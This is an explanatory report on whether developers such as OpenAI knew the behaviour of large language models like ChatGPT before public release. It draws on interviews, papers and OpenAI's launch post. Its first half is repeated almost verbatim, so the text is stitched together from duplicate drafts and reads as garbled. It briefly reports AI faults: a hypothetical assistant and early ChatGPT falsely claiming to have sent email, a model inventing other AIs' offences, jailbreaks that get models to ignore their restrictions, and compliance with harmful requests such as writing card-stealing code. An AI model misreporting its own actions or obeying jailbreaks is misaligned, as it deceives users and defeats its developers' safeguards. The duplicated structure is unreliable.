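# How much of the behaviour of large language models developers knew before public release

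## What would it mean for a developer to know a model's behaviour in advance?

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and other output in reply to what a person types. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Almost a billion people now use systems of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Companies test a new model before they release it and commonly publish some of the results. After release, users report abilities, failures and uses that the company had not announced. People disagree about whether the developers already knew of them. Some researchers, several of them at the companies themselves, think developers release models without knowing much of what the models can do. Others think developers know a good deal more than they publish.

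### How a model comes to behave as it does

Ordinary software does what programmers wrote it to do. A calculator takes square roots because somebody decided it should and wrote the instructions. The developers of a language model instead start with an artificial neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers ("weights") that determine how the program turns an input into an output. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples. In the first stage, pre-training, the network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The procedure then shifts the weights so that the word that really followed gets a higher probability in similar contexts (Bowman 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*). Some weeks or months of this produce what developers call a base model.

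A base model only continues text. Given an instruction, it will probably continue writing the instruction instead of following it. A user can get round this with a prompt (the text the model receives) whose most likely continuation is also the answer, such as Bowman's example, "The translation of 'cat' in French is". To make an assistant, developers train the base model further. They adjust it to match good answers that people have written, then strengthen or weaken particular behaviours according to people's ratings of its replies. Finally, they put the model in a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps web search.

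A model's reply to a prompt depends partly on chance. Suppose that after "My favourite season is" the model assigns a probability of 50 percent to "autumn", 30 percent to "spring" and the rest to other words. The software usually draws one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Two replies to the same prompt can therefore differ from the fourth word onward, and one can be correct while the other is false.

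No one writes down a list of functions at any point in this process. Developers can forecast a model's average error in predicting the next word, which falls along a smooth curve as they add data, computing power and weights, but particular skills do not follow that curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 percent of sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Bowman compares investing in a larger model to buying a "mystery box", because the company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones. The company cannot identify them by inspecting the finished weights either. The *International AI Safety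 Report 2026* states that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

A developer can hope to predict where a model will succeed and where it will fail. Knowing the model's behaviour cannot mean having its design on paper, because a general-purpose model has no specification against which anyone could verify it. Nor does it require predicting every sentence, since people want some of the output to be new to them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes both points, and it illustrates the prediction of success and failure with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5 percent on average. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another as the fog thickens, and two show no simple pattern. A company that knows only the average knows very little about any of the six, but if it also knows which car does worse in fog, it can keep that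 car off the road on foggy days.

### What "before release" refers to

Several groups usually use a model before the public does. Staff use it first, sometimes for a long time, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Invited testers come next. Programmers may then get access through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive replies. The public product can come months later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's site, through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open.

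Whether a developer knew of a behaviour in advance depends on which stage of release is meant. If a paying programmer discovers an ability in May and the company opens the model to everyone in September, the company may well have known of the ability before public release, even though an outsider found it. Here, "public release" means the day the general public can first use a given model. It applies to a given model because companies keep retraining and adjusting their products after launch, and each new version can behave differently from the one the testers saw.

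### Four things a developer may have done

People who argue over what a company "knew" often mean different things. A developer may have *foreseen* a behaviour, meaning that someone wrote it down as possible. It may have *observed* the behaviour at least once, or *measured* it by estimating how often or how well it occurs. It may also have *disclosed* the behaviour to the public.

A hypothetical company is developing an assistant that can send e-mail. In January an engineer adds to a list of risks that the assistant might claim to have done something it has not. The company has now foreseen the fault, but nobody has observed it. In March an invited tester observes it when the assistant says it has sent a message to a colleague as asked, but the outbox is empty. In June a team runs 2,000 such requests, checks the outbox each time and counts 46 false claims, a rate of 2.3 percent. In September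 the company releases the assistant and includes this rate in its system card, the report in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found.

The steps need not come in this order, and a company can skip any of them. The tester might have found the fault by chance, without the engineer's note. The company might warn in its system card that the assistant "can make mistakes about its actions", which discloses the possibility but gives no measurement. Or it might leave the fault out, and outsiders reading the card could not tell this company from one that had never noticed. The case is harder if the June team tested short requests and, after release, people who work with the assistant for an hour at a stretch get a false claim one time in five. The company knew of the fault but not how bad it was in long sessions. Critics would be right to report that users had exposed a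 new problem, and the company would be right to reply that the problem was in its system card.

The difference between observing a behaviour and measuring how often it occurs matters more for language models than for ordinary software. In a conventional program, one wrong result is enough to show a bug. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) points out that engineers expect a trained model to make occasional mistakes, so they judge it by its failure rate. A single success also proves little, since the model may have memorised that case from its training text. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one current way to estimate a rate, called deployment simulation. The developer uses the unreleased model to generate new replies to past users' conversations, and estimates from them how the model will behave after release.

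### Abilities, faults and uses

"Behaviour" covers anything a model does in response to input, wanted or unwanted. A model has an ability if it can do a task when suitably prompted, whether or not anyone has tried. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which a suitable prompt or other steering can bring out, from absent ones, which would need further training. The two look the same from the outside until someone finds the right prompt. Bowman therefore warns that a failed attempt is poor evidence of inability, because a model often fails at a task and then does it correctly once the user rewords the request.

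A fault is a behaviour that the developer would not want, such as flattery, threats or the false claims about e-mail. A use is what people employ the model for, and it can surprise a company that already understood the behaviour behind it. For example, the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. People already knew that GPT-3 could do this, but the players had found a way to use the game as a general-purpose text generator.

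### The dispute

Ganguli and colleagues make the main argument that developers do not fully know a model's behaviour in advance. A model accepts any text on any subject, and an ability appears only when a prompt calls for it. Testers can try only a finite number of prompts, on subjects that occur to them, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until a user asks for them. Testing smaller models first does not solve the problem, because a large model can have abilities that a small one lacks. Even after a model has been trained, Ganguli and colleagues write, creators and users "may not be aware of most of its (possibly harmful) capabilities".

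Researchers at Anthropic tested language models on a task for which they thought nobody should use one. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest, with 52 billion weights, was right 63 percent of the time, against 66 percent for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for this purpose. When the description mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new offence was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones; for COMPAS the ratio was 1.92. The models had gained an ability along with a serious fault, in a field where no one had deployed them. I would not read too much into the result, since the researchers worked at a developer and found the behaviour because they thought to look. The experiment shows that models can have such abilities and faults in areas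 no one has tested, but not how much a company leaves untested at release.

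## What would it mean for a developer to know a model's behaviour in advance?

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output in response to what a person types. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, run on such models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Companies test a new model before they release it and commonly publish some of the results. After release, users report abilities, failures and uses that the company had not announced. People disagree about whether the developers already knew of them. Some researchers, including several at the companies, think developers release models without knowing much of what the models can do. The opposing view is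 that developers know much more than they publish.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

Ordinary software does what programmers wrote it to do. A calculator takes square roots because somebody decided that it should and wrote the instructions. Developers of a language model instead start with an artificial neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers ("weights") that determine how the program turns an input into an output. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples. In the first stage, pre-training, the network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The procedure then shifts the weights so that the word that actually followed gets a higher probability in similar contexts (Bowman, 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*). After weeks or months of this, developers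 have a "base model".

A base model only continues text. If someone types an instruction, it tends to continue the instruction instead of following it. A user can get round this by writing a prompt (the text the model receives) whose most likely continuation is also the answer. Bowman's example is "The translation of 'cat' in French is". To make an assistant, developers train the base model further to match good answers that people have written, and then strengthen or weaken particular behaviours according to people's ratings of its replies. Finally, they put the model inside a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps a web search.

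A model's replies depend partly on chance. Suppose that after the words "My favourite season is" the model assigns a probability of 50 percent to "autumn", 30 percent to "spring" and the rest to other words. The software usually picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Two replies to the same prompt can therefore differ from the first word, and one may contain an error that the other lacks.

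Nobody writes down a list of the model's functions during this process. Developers can forecast its average error in predicting the next word, which falls along a smooth curve as they add data, computing power and weights, but particular skills do not follow that curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 percent of sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Bowman compares investing in a larger model to buying a "mystery box", because the company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones. It also cannot identify them by inspecting the finished weights, since as of 2026 researchers often cannot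 trace how a given input leads to a given output.

A developer can hope to predict where a model will succeed and where it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that a general-purpose model has no specification to verify it against, so knowing its behaviour cannot mean having its design on paper. Nor does it require predicting every sentence, since people want some of the output to be new to them. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5 percent on average. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, another's depend on the fog, and two show no simple pattern. The average tells a company very little about any of the six, but a company that knows how fog affects the second system can avoid using it in conditions where it is likely to fail.

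### What "before release" refers to

Several groups usually use a model before the public does. Staff use it first, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Invited testers may come next. Then programmers may get access through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and receive replies. The public product can come months later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open.

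Any claim about advance knowledge depends on the stage of release it refers to. In this report, "public release" means the day a given model becomes available to the general public. If a paying programmer discovers an ability in May and the company opens the model to everyone in September, the company may well have known of the ability before public release, even though an outsider found it. The definition refers to a given model because companies keep adjusting their products after launch, and a new version can behave differently from the one that testers saw.

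### Four things a developer may have done

People who argue over what a company "knew" often mean different things. A developer may have *foreseen* a behaviour, meaning someone wrote it down as possible. It may have *observed* the behaviour at least once, or *measured* it by estimating how often or how well the model does it. It may also have *disclosed* the behaviour to the public.

Suppose a company is developing an assistant that can send email. In January, an engineer adds to a list of risks that the assistant might claim to have done something it has not done. The company has now foreseen the fault, but nobody has observed it. In March, an invited tester asks the assistant to email a colleague, receives a reply that the message was sent, and finds that it was not. The company has now observed the fault. In June, a team runs 2,000 such requests, checks the outbox each time and counts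 46 false claims, a rate of 2.3 percent. In September, the company releases the assistant and publishes this rate in a system card, the report in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found.

The steps need not come in this order, and a company can skip some of them. The tester might have found the fault by chance, without the engineer's note. The company might warn in the system card that the assistant "can make mistakes about its actions", which discloses that the fault is possible but not how often it was measured. If the company left the fault out, outsiders reading the card could not tell whether it had noticed. The case is harder to judge if the June team used short requests and, after release, people who work with the assistant for an hour at a stretch get a false claim one time in five. The company knew of the fault but not how bad it was in long sessions.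 Critics would correctly report that users had exposed a serious problem, and the company would correctly reply that the problem was in its system card.

Observing a behaviour and measuring it differ more for language models than for ordinary software. In a conventional program, one wrong result shows a bug. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) points out that engineers expect a trained model to make occasional mistakes, so they judge it by its failure rate. A single success also proves little, since the model may have memorised that case from its training text. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one current way to get a rate, in which the developer uses the unreleased model to regenerate replies in past user conversations and estimates from them how it will behave in service.

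### Abilities, faults and uses

"Behaviour" covers anything a model does in response to input, wanted or unwanted. A model has an ability if it can do a task when suitably prompted, whether or not anyone has tried, which makes abilities hard to know about. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which a suitable prompt or other steering can bring out, from absent ones, which would need further training. The two look the same from the outside until someone finds the right prompt. Bowman warns that a failed attempt is poor evidence of inability, because a model often fails at a task and then does it correctly once the user rewords the request.

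A fault is a behaviour that the developer would not want, such as flattery, threats or the false claims about e-mail. A use is what people employ the model for, and it can surprise a developer that already understood the behaviour behind it. Ganguli and colleagues discuss the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic. People already knew that GPT-3 could write on all sorts of topics, but the players had found a way to use the game as a general-purpose text generator.

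### The dispute

The main argument that developers do not know a model's behaviour in advance starts from how open-ended the models are. A model accepts text on any subject, and an ability becomes visible only when a prompt calls for it. Testers can enter only a finite number of prompts, on subjects that occur to them, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until a user happens to ask. Testing smaller models first does not solve the problem, because a large model can have abilities that a small one lacks. Ganguli and colleagues write that even after training, creators and users "may not be aware of most" of a model's capabilities. Even when testers choose the question, they may not be able to predict the answer. When the researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems, with details that it had made up.

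The researchers also tested the argument on a task for which they thought nobody should use a language model. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63 percent of the time, against 66 percent for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. When the description mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new offence was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model had gained both an ability and a serious fault in a field where hardly anyone would have thought to test it. But the researchers worked at a developer, Anthropic, and found this behaviour because they looked for it, so the experiment cannot show how much a company leaves unexplored when it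 releases a model.

Bowman argues that developers have limited awareness of a model's capabilities when they decide whether to deploy it, because no known procedure can rule out surprises. His example is step-by-step prompting, which users discovered in GPT-3. The claim is hard to contest but modest, since it would hold whether a company met one surprise a year or one every day.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was blunter in March 2023, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what the model could do (quoted in Willison 2023). Clark was writing about a competitor's product. He also co-wrote the 2022 paper, and Bowman listed Anthropic as one of his affiliations, so the three statements are not independent of one another, though that doesn't make them wrong. They are based on the nature of the technology,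 not on OpenAI's internal records.

Those who think developers knew the main behaviours can still accept that surprises are always possible. The same papers contain support for their view. Ganguli and colleagues list problems that developers knew about before deployment but could not reliably fix, including racist and sexist remarks and invented facts. Bowman mentions that OpenAI spent significant effort trying to remove GPT-4's skill at teaching laypeople to prepare biological weapons, which it could hardly have done without having seen that skill.

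The opposing view also holds that developers may have known about a behaviour even if their public documents don't mention it. Developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that much of this stays unpublished. The point is sound, but it only removes an argument for ignorance. It is not evidence that developers knew, and internal records can't support either side until they are released. Those who hold this view also argue that reporters often mistake a company's surprise at a product's popularity, as with ChatGPT, for surprise at what the model did.

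The balance may have changed since GPT-4. Researchers use "overhang" for the gap between what a model can do and what people have so far got it to do. In a comment on the forum post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, one reader argues that evaluators gained little from trying to draw out models' abilities themselves, compared with waiting six months for developers to improve their training. The reader takes this as some evidence that the gap is small, but concedes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had revealed a gap that further training could close. This inference is informal and concerns only abilities.

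### Three versions of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that developers did not know about some of a model's behaviours at release. Bowman's argument makes this likely for any model, and one well-documented case is enough to prove it. The second is that developers did not know about many important behaviours, where "important" can mean that the behaviour changed how people used the model or led the developer to alter it. Only a series of dated cases could establish this. The strongest is that developers did not know about most behaviours. The open-endedness of models makes this possible, but Ganguli and colleagues say only that it "may" be true.

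"Most" implies a proportion, and a proportion needs an agreed way of counting. *The Master Key Hypothesis* offers a formal definition on which a capability is present if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \geq \tau$$

Here *Q* is a range of questions, *P* a range of ways to phrase the prompt, *m* the score for each reply and *τ* a threshold. The average score must stay clearly above the threshold, even when the wording changes slightly. Anyone counting abilities has to choose all four. The 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 got 8 percent of three-digit additions right, so it counts as having that ability if the threshold is 5 percent but not if it is 50 percent.

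How finely behaviours are divided matters even more. Suppose a developer has tested addition and subtraction with numbers of one to five digits, but has failed to notice that its model flatters people. If arithmetic is one behaviour and flattery another, the developer knew half of the model's behaviours. If each operation at each length counts separately, it knew 10 out of 11, or 91 percent. If flattery is also split into 40 behaviours by subject, such as poems, business plans and medical theories, the figure drops to 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. The model and what the developer knows about it are the same in all three cases. However finely behaviours are divided, the total also has to include those that nobody has found yet.

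## What did OpenAI know about ChatGPT before it was released?

We can take particular behaviours of a model and ask what its developer had done about each by the day of release, though nobody can list everything a model does. ChatGPT is a good model to start with. OpenAI opened it to the public, free of charge, on 30 November 2022. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), an article for Fortune, reports that more than a million people tried it within five days. OpenAI's staff have told interviewers ever since how much this surprised them.

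### The models that came before ChatGPT

OpenAI had offered language models to programmers since GPT-3, a base model, in 2020. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, recalled in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that base models were hard to prompt, so OpenAI trained versions to follow plain instructions. The company released one of these versions, InstructGPT, in January 2022, according to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). This oral history for MIT Technology Review is the fullest early account by the people involved.

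The conversational format came from a different project, WebGPT, which searched the web and wrote answers to questions. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) dates WebGPT to December 2021. Schulman worked on it and saw that people who get an answer want to ask a follow-up, and that ambiguous questions often need a clarifying question in return. His team made the next version a chat assistant and built it on GPT-3.5, an updated GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. They soon found that it was good at helping with code. Within a day of the launch, ChatGPT debugged a software executive's code at his request. The team had observed this ability months before, and OpenAI had disclosed it in the launch post, where the first sample conversation is about a faulty program.

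Programmers had been using much of the same technology for most of the year. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that "the same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year. For GPT-3.5 this can mean ten or eleven months at most, given when its training ended. Schulman said in the same article that ChatGPT did not differ much from its predecessors on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), so OpenAI had measured at least some of its abilities. Schulman told Patel that another instruction-following model, which OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT, would have come "decently close" to it inside a chat window, though it was worse at facts and at recognising what it could not do.

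OpenAI therefore probably knew about ChatGPT's main abilities before release. The evidence that it knew about less obvious behaviours is weaker. Nobody would have seen an ability on the API if no programmer had prompted for it, and the further training changed how the model replied. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said that adding conversational examples had turned out to have a big positive effect, which suggests that the people who added them had expected a smaller one. He did not say whether the team noticed this before or after the launch.

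### What the testers found

Some people tested ChatGPT by using it and others by trying to break it. Accounts of the first group differ. Schulman told Kara Manke, in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that OpenAI had tried the chat model on 30 or 40 friends and relatives, who liked it although "no one really raved about it". The Verge puts the group at about 50. Fedus recalled that about 10 percent of them, which would be five people, used it every day, but two company founders in the group talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman remembered about 200 testers, whom OpenAI had to pay. They may have been a separate group.

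The accounts describe what these testers thought of the product but hardly mention what they discovered about its behaviour. Brockman told Kahn that testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about, and for a while OpenAI worked on specialised chatbots for professionals instead. Schulman and Fedus remembered the testers' response as encouraging. None of the three mentions a fault that a friend or relative discovered.

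According to The Verge, OpenAI concentrated on red teaming the model in the last two weeks before the launch, when most of the system was ready but its security weaknesses were still untested. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. "Everybody" is probably an exaggeration, since Willison (2023) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not realise that the launch had happened. They could have joined in the testing without knowing the date, but knowledge of how the model behaved may have been limited to one team.

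Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that testing turned up unwanted replies, all of them of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. The team took this as a reason to go ahead, because GPT-3.5 had been in use for months and they considered it safe enough. In what Schulman called "limited evaluations", ChatGPT also seemed a bit more factual and safer than other models. This argument about risk has a gap, because programmers building products may use a model quite differently from a million curious people with a free chat window. But it does show that the team had seen unwanted replies before release, recognised them from an earlier model and compared the two models at least roughly.

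### The faults OpenAI listed on launch day

OpenAI's launch post (2022) is better evidence than any of these memories because OpenAI wrote it before knowing how the public would react. The post lists five limitations. The table shows the status of each on 30 November 2022 and what the later accounts record about the first weeks.

| Fault in the launch post | Status at release | First weeks after release |
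|---|---|---|
| Plausible answers that are false or make no sense | Foreseen, observed, disclosed; measured against other models, figures unpublished | Immediate criticism of its accuracy |
| Different answers when the user rewords or repeats a prompt | Observed, disclosed | No complaint that staff recalled |
| Long-windedness and stock phrases | Foreseen, observed, disclosed | Complaints, then updates within weeks |
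| Guessing what an unclear request means | Foreseen, observed, disclosed | No complaint that staff recalled |
| Obeying harmful requests; biased replies | Foreseen, observed, disclosed; measured against other models, figures unpublished | Malicious code, offensive songs, complaints of bias |

The "foreseen" entries are based partly on how OpenAI trained the model. The people who rated its replies used criteria that included truthfulness, and Leike said the model was meant to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear. Whoever set these aims must have thought of the corresponding faults. In the post, OpenAI attributes the long-windedness to trainers' preference for longer answers and to what it calls a well-known problem, citing two earlier papers.

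OpenAI had also studied the false answers closely enough to give three reasons in the post why they were hard to remove. First, during the stage of training that rewards preferred replies, there was no source of truth to check a reply against. Second, training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions that it could answer correctly. Third, answers written by people could teach the model the wrong lesson, because the right reply depends on what the model knows rather than what the writer knows. For example, if a trainer confidently names a capital that the model does not know, the model may learn to name capitals confidently whether or not it has the information.

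The post gives much less information about how often any of this happened. According to the post, ChatGPT "sometimes" writes false answers, is "often" too wordy and "usually" guesses at what an unclear request means. In the first sample conversation, however, it asks for more context before trying to repair the code. A reader could tell that both behaviours occurred, but not which to expect from the next request.

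The post mentions "substantial reductions" in harmful and untruthful replies. Schulman later made the noticeably weaker claim that the model was a bit more factual and safe. The post may be comparing it with models that had not had this training, while Schulman may be comparing it with InstructGPT, which had. Outsiders cannot check either claim without the figures.

### What users found, and what the post left out

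Users quickly got ChatGPT to produce things that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Heaven mentions songs about God's love for rapist priests and code that steals credit card numbers. Agarwal said that many of the worst examples were jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. She and Leike insisted that the team had known jailbreaks were possible. The launch post gives their claim general support, as it warns that the model will sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

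It is less clear how well they understood the problem. Agarwal said in the interview that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got round the refusals, but also that users had to try "convoluted methods". Both can be true of different requests. Nobody in the interview said how many attempts a typical jailbreak needed, which a team that had measured this could have done. Jailbreaking is therefore best classed as foreseen and, in broad terms, disclosed. The red team probably observed it too, although the accounts do not describe a particular case from before the launch.

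Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would "probe and care about the politics of ChatGPT", and he thought that better choices in collecting training data might have reduced the problem. The post had warned of biased behaviour, which could be read to include political slant, but it did not mention political slant specifically. The oversight Schulman described was partly about users rather than the model.

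The team also seems to have known about faults that the launch post did not name. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or offer to call a taxi, though they could do neither. The team added about 30 training examples in which the model explained that it lacked such an ability, and the correction carried over to many other abilities it lacked. This case resembles the imaginary email assistant in the previous section. Schulman did not say exactly when this happened, but Leike said that one aim of the model's training was for it not to claim abilities it lacked, which suggests that the team observed the fault and worked to correct it before release.

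In a smaller example, Fedus told The Verge two years later that the team had set expectations low because ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic." The post includes a general warning about incorrect answers but doesn't mention arithmetic.

OpenAI did not claim to have found all of ChatGPT's faults. In the post, it asked users for feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of", particularly on harmful replies in ordinary use, and announced a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Leike said afterwards that it was very hard to foresee everything that happens once a system is released. Yet none of the four people Heaven interviewed named a kind of fault that was wholly new to them; Schulman came closest with his remark about politics. This is some evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT's main faults. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew the rare ones, because the staff were describing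 what had gone viral or what users had reported, and users would not have reported bad answers they did not recognise.

### What surprised the people who built it

Nearly all the surprise that insiders describe is about ChatGPT's popularity. Leike said that the team was surprised, was trying to catch up, and did not understand why the product had spread so fast. Schulman had expected it to gain a following, but nothing like mainstream success. Fedus was surprised at how well people received it, and Agarwal at how much they used it. Agarwal added that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising the models can be to everyone else.

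The executives Kahn quotes in Fortune were also talking about ChatGPT's popularity. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, called its sudden spread "definitely surprising". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

Brockman was surprised by how useful people found ChatGPT. He admitted to Kahn that he had not known whether it would work as a public product. In February 2023 he told Forbes that nobody on the staff had thought "This is really useful" (quoted in Willison 2025). In 2026 he told Stratechery that his "prediction error" had been about whether people would love and want GPT-3.5. He explained that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022 (OpenAI released it the following March), and that once the staff had used it they saw only flaws in the older model. On the first anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, he wrote that the team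 had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4 (reported by Business Insider).

This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the staff undervalued ChatGPT because they knew its faults so well. The public had never used GPT-4 and compared ChatGPT with the chatbots they had already tried. But surprise at how useful ChatGPT was is harder to separate from ignorance of its behaviour than surprise at how popular it was, because people who find a tool unimpressive tend not to try it on many tasks. Within a day of the launch, users had asked ChatGPT for a biscuit recipe, a script for the comedy series *Seinfeld*, answers to medical questions and prompts for an image generator. The staff surely knew that it could write on all these subjects, but the interviews do not cover whether anyone had checked that the results were good enough to be useful to a food blogger or a dermatologist.

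Nobody in these interviews describes learning after release that the model could do something its makers had thought impossible. Fedus came closest when he said that he had enjoyed watching people's "diverse and creative applications", but he was talking about how people used the model.

### The bets on user numbers

Before the launch, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to the passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison quotes. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested that the number might reach a million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic. The reports disagree about the highest guess, unless they describe two different contests. Most guesses in the Slack poll were too low by a factor of 20 to 100.

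These guesses are evidence of how much demand employees expected, not of how well they knew the model's behaviour. The number of people who try a product in its first week depends on its price, how easily they can get to it and whether their friends are posting screenshots. An employee who had never used the model could have won the bet by guessing a million, even against a colleague who could predict every reply it would give.

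OpenAI's earlier products show that models that behave similarly can attract very different levels of demand. Closely related models with similar benchmark scores had been on the API for months, but OpenAI had not pitched them to the public. The company had also demonstrated a chatbot earlier in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's conference for programmers, and according to The Verge it attracted almost no interest. In November, anyone could use ChatGPT for free in a chat window. Schulman thought it caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made up slightly less.

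Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made problems the team already knew about "bubble up and become critical". A rate of bad replies that was tolerable in a small research preview produced a great many bad replies once millions of people were using ChatGPT.

### How far to trust the recollections

Almost everything insiders have said about what they thought before the release dates from after ChatGPT's success. Kahn's article appeared eight weeks after the launch and Heaven's after three months. The Verge spoke to the team two years after the launch, and Brockman's interview with Stratechery came nearly four years after it. Over that time, the reported number of testers grew from 30 or 40 to 200, and descriptions of them ranged from pleased friends to people OpenAI had to pay. Faulty memory may explain some of these differences, and the speakers may also have been describing different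 stages of a project that lasted most of a year.

The speakers also had reasons to tell the story as they did. Describing ChatGPT as a modest experiment that became a sensation makes OpenAI look talented and free of hype. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the timing of the launch with OpenAI's fundraising at the time, though the company called the timing a coincidence. Saying that the team already knew about jailbreaks, meanwhile, makes the release look careful. These incentives favour the account given in the interviews, that OpenAI was surprised by the demand but not by the faults.

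Some of what OpenAI's staff said can be checked against what the company published on the day of release. Altman's announcement, which Willison also quotes, called ChatGPT "an early demo" with "a lot of limitations", which confirms that expectations were low at the time. The five listed faults are equally well supported. Schulman's admission about politics is somewhat more credible because it did not make him look good. The claims about the red team's findings, the evaluations before launch and the false reports of sent emails have much less support, because they come only from people who worked on the product. OpenAI's launch post contains neither the test results nor the dates that would confirm them.

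## Did developers foresee what people would use the models for?

OpenAI's staff misjudged how many people would want ChatGPT, but they might still have foreseen what people would use it for. OpenAI published lists of likely uses years before the launch, and these are better evidence than recollections. Later studies of real conversations make it possible to check those lists.

### The forecasts of 2019 and 2020

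OpenAI published the first list of possible uses in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, the post that announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It expected such systems to lead to writing assistants, better "dialogue agents" (programs that hold a conversation), translation and speech recognition. It also named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI added that there might be others "we can't yet anticipate". Because of these concerns, it withheld the full model and released a much smaller version.

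Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watched what people did with them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that people had used GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and build games and chatbots. One programmer had built a trial system for answering medical questions. The researchers expected people to use larger models in similar ways.

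Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse by monitoring online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly after press coverage, but very few had plans and none shared code clearly intended for misuse. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* also reported that no fake news article by GPT-2 was known to have spread widely. Solaiman and colleagues warned that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe. They also expected someone to build an easy public interface for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse the technology, though they could not say when. OpenAI opened its own API seven months later, at first to a limited group.

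*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, listed search, question answering and stories for games among the useful applications. Its list of misuses included fraudulent student essays and abuse of legal and governmental processes. The researchers explained that such a list would have gaps because people often misuse a model in settings its makers never had in mind. They also wrote that a powerful model could assist "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text". That forecast was too broad to give OpenAI much help in deciding what to prepare for.

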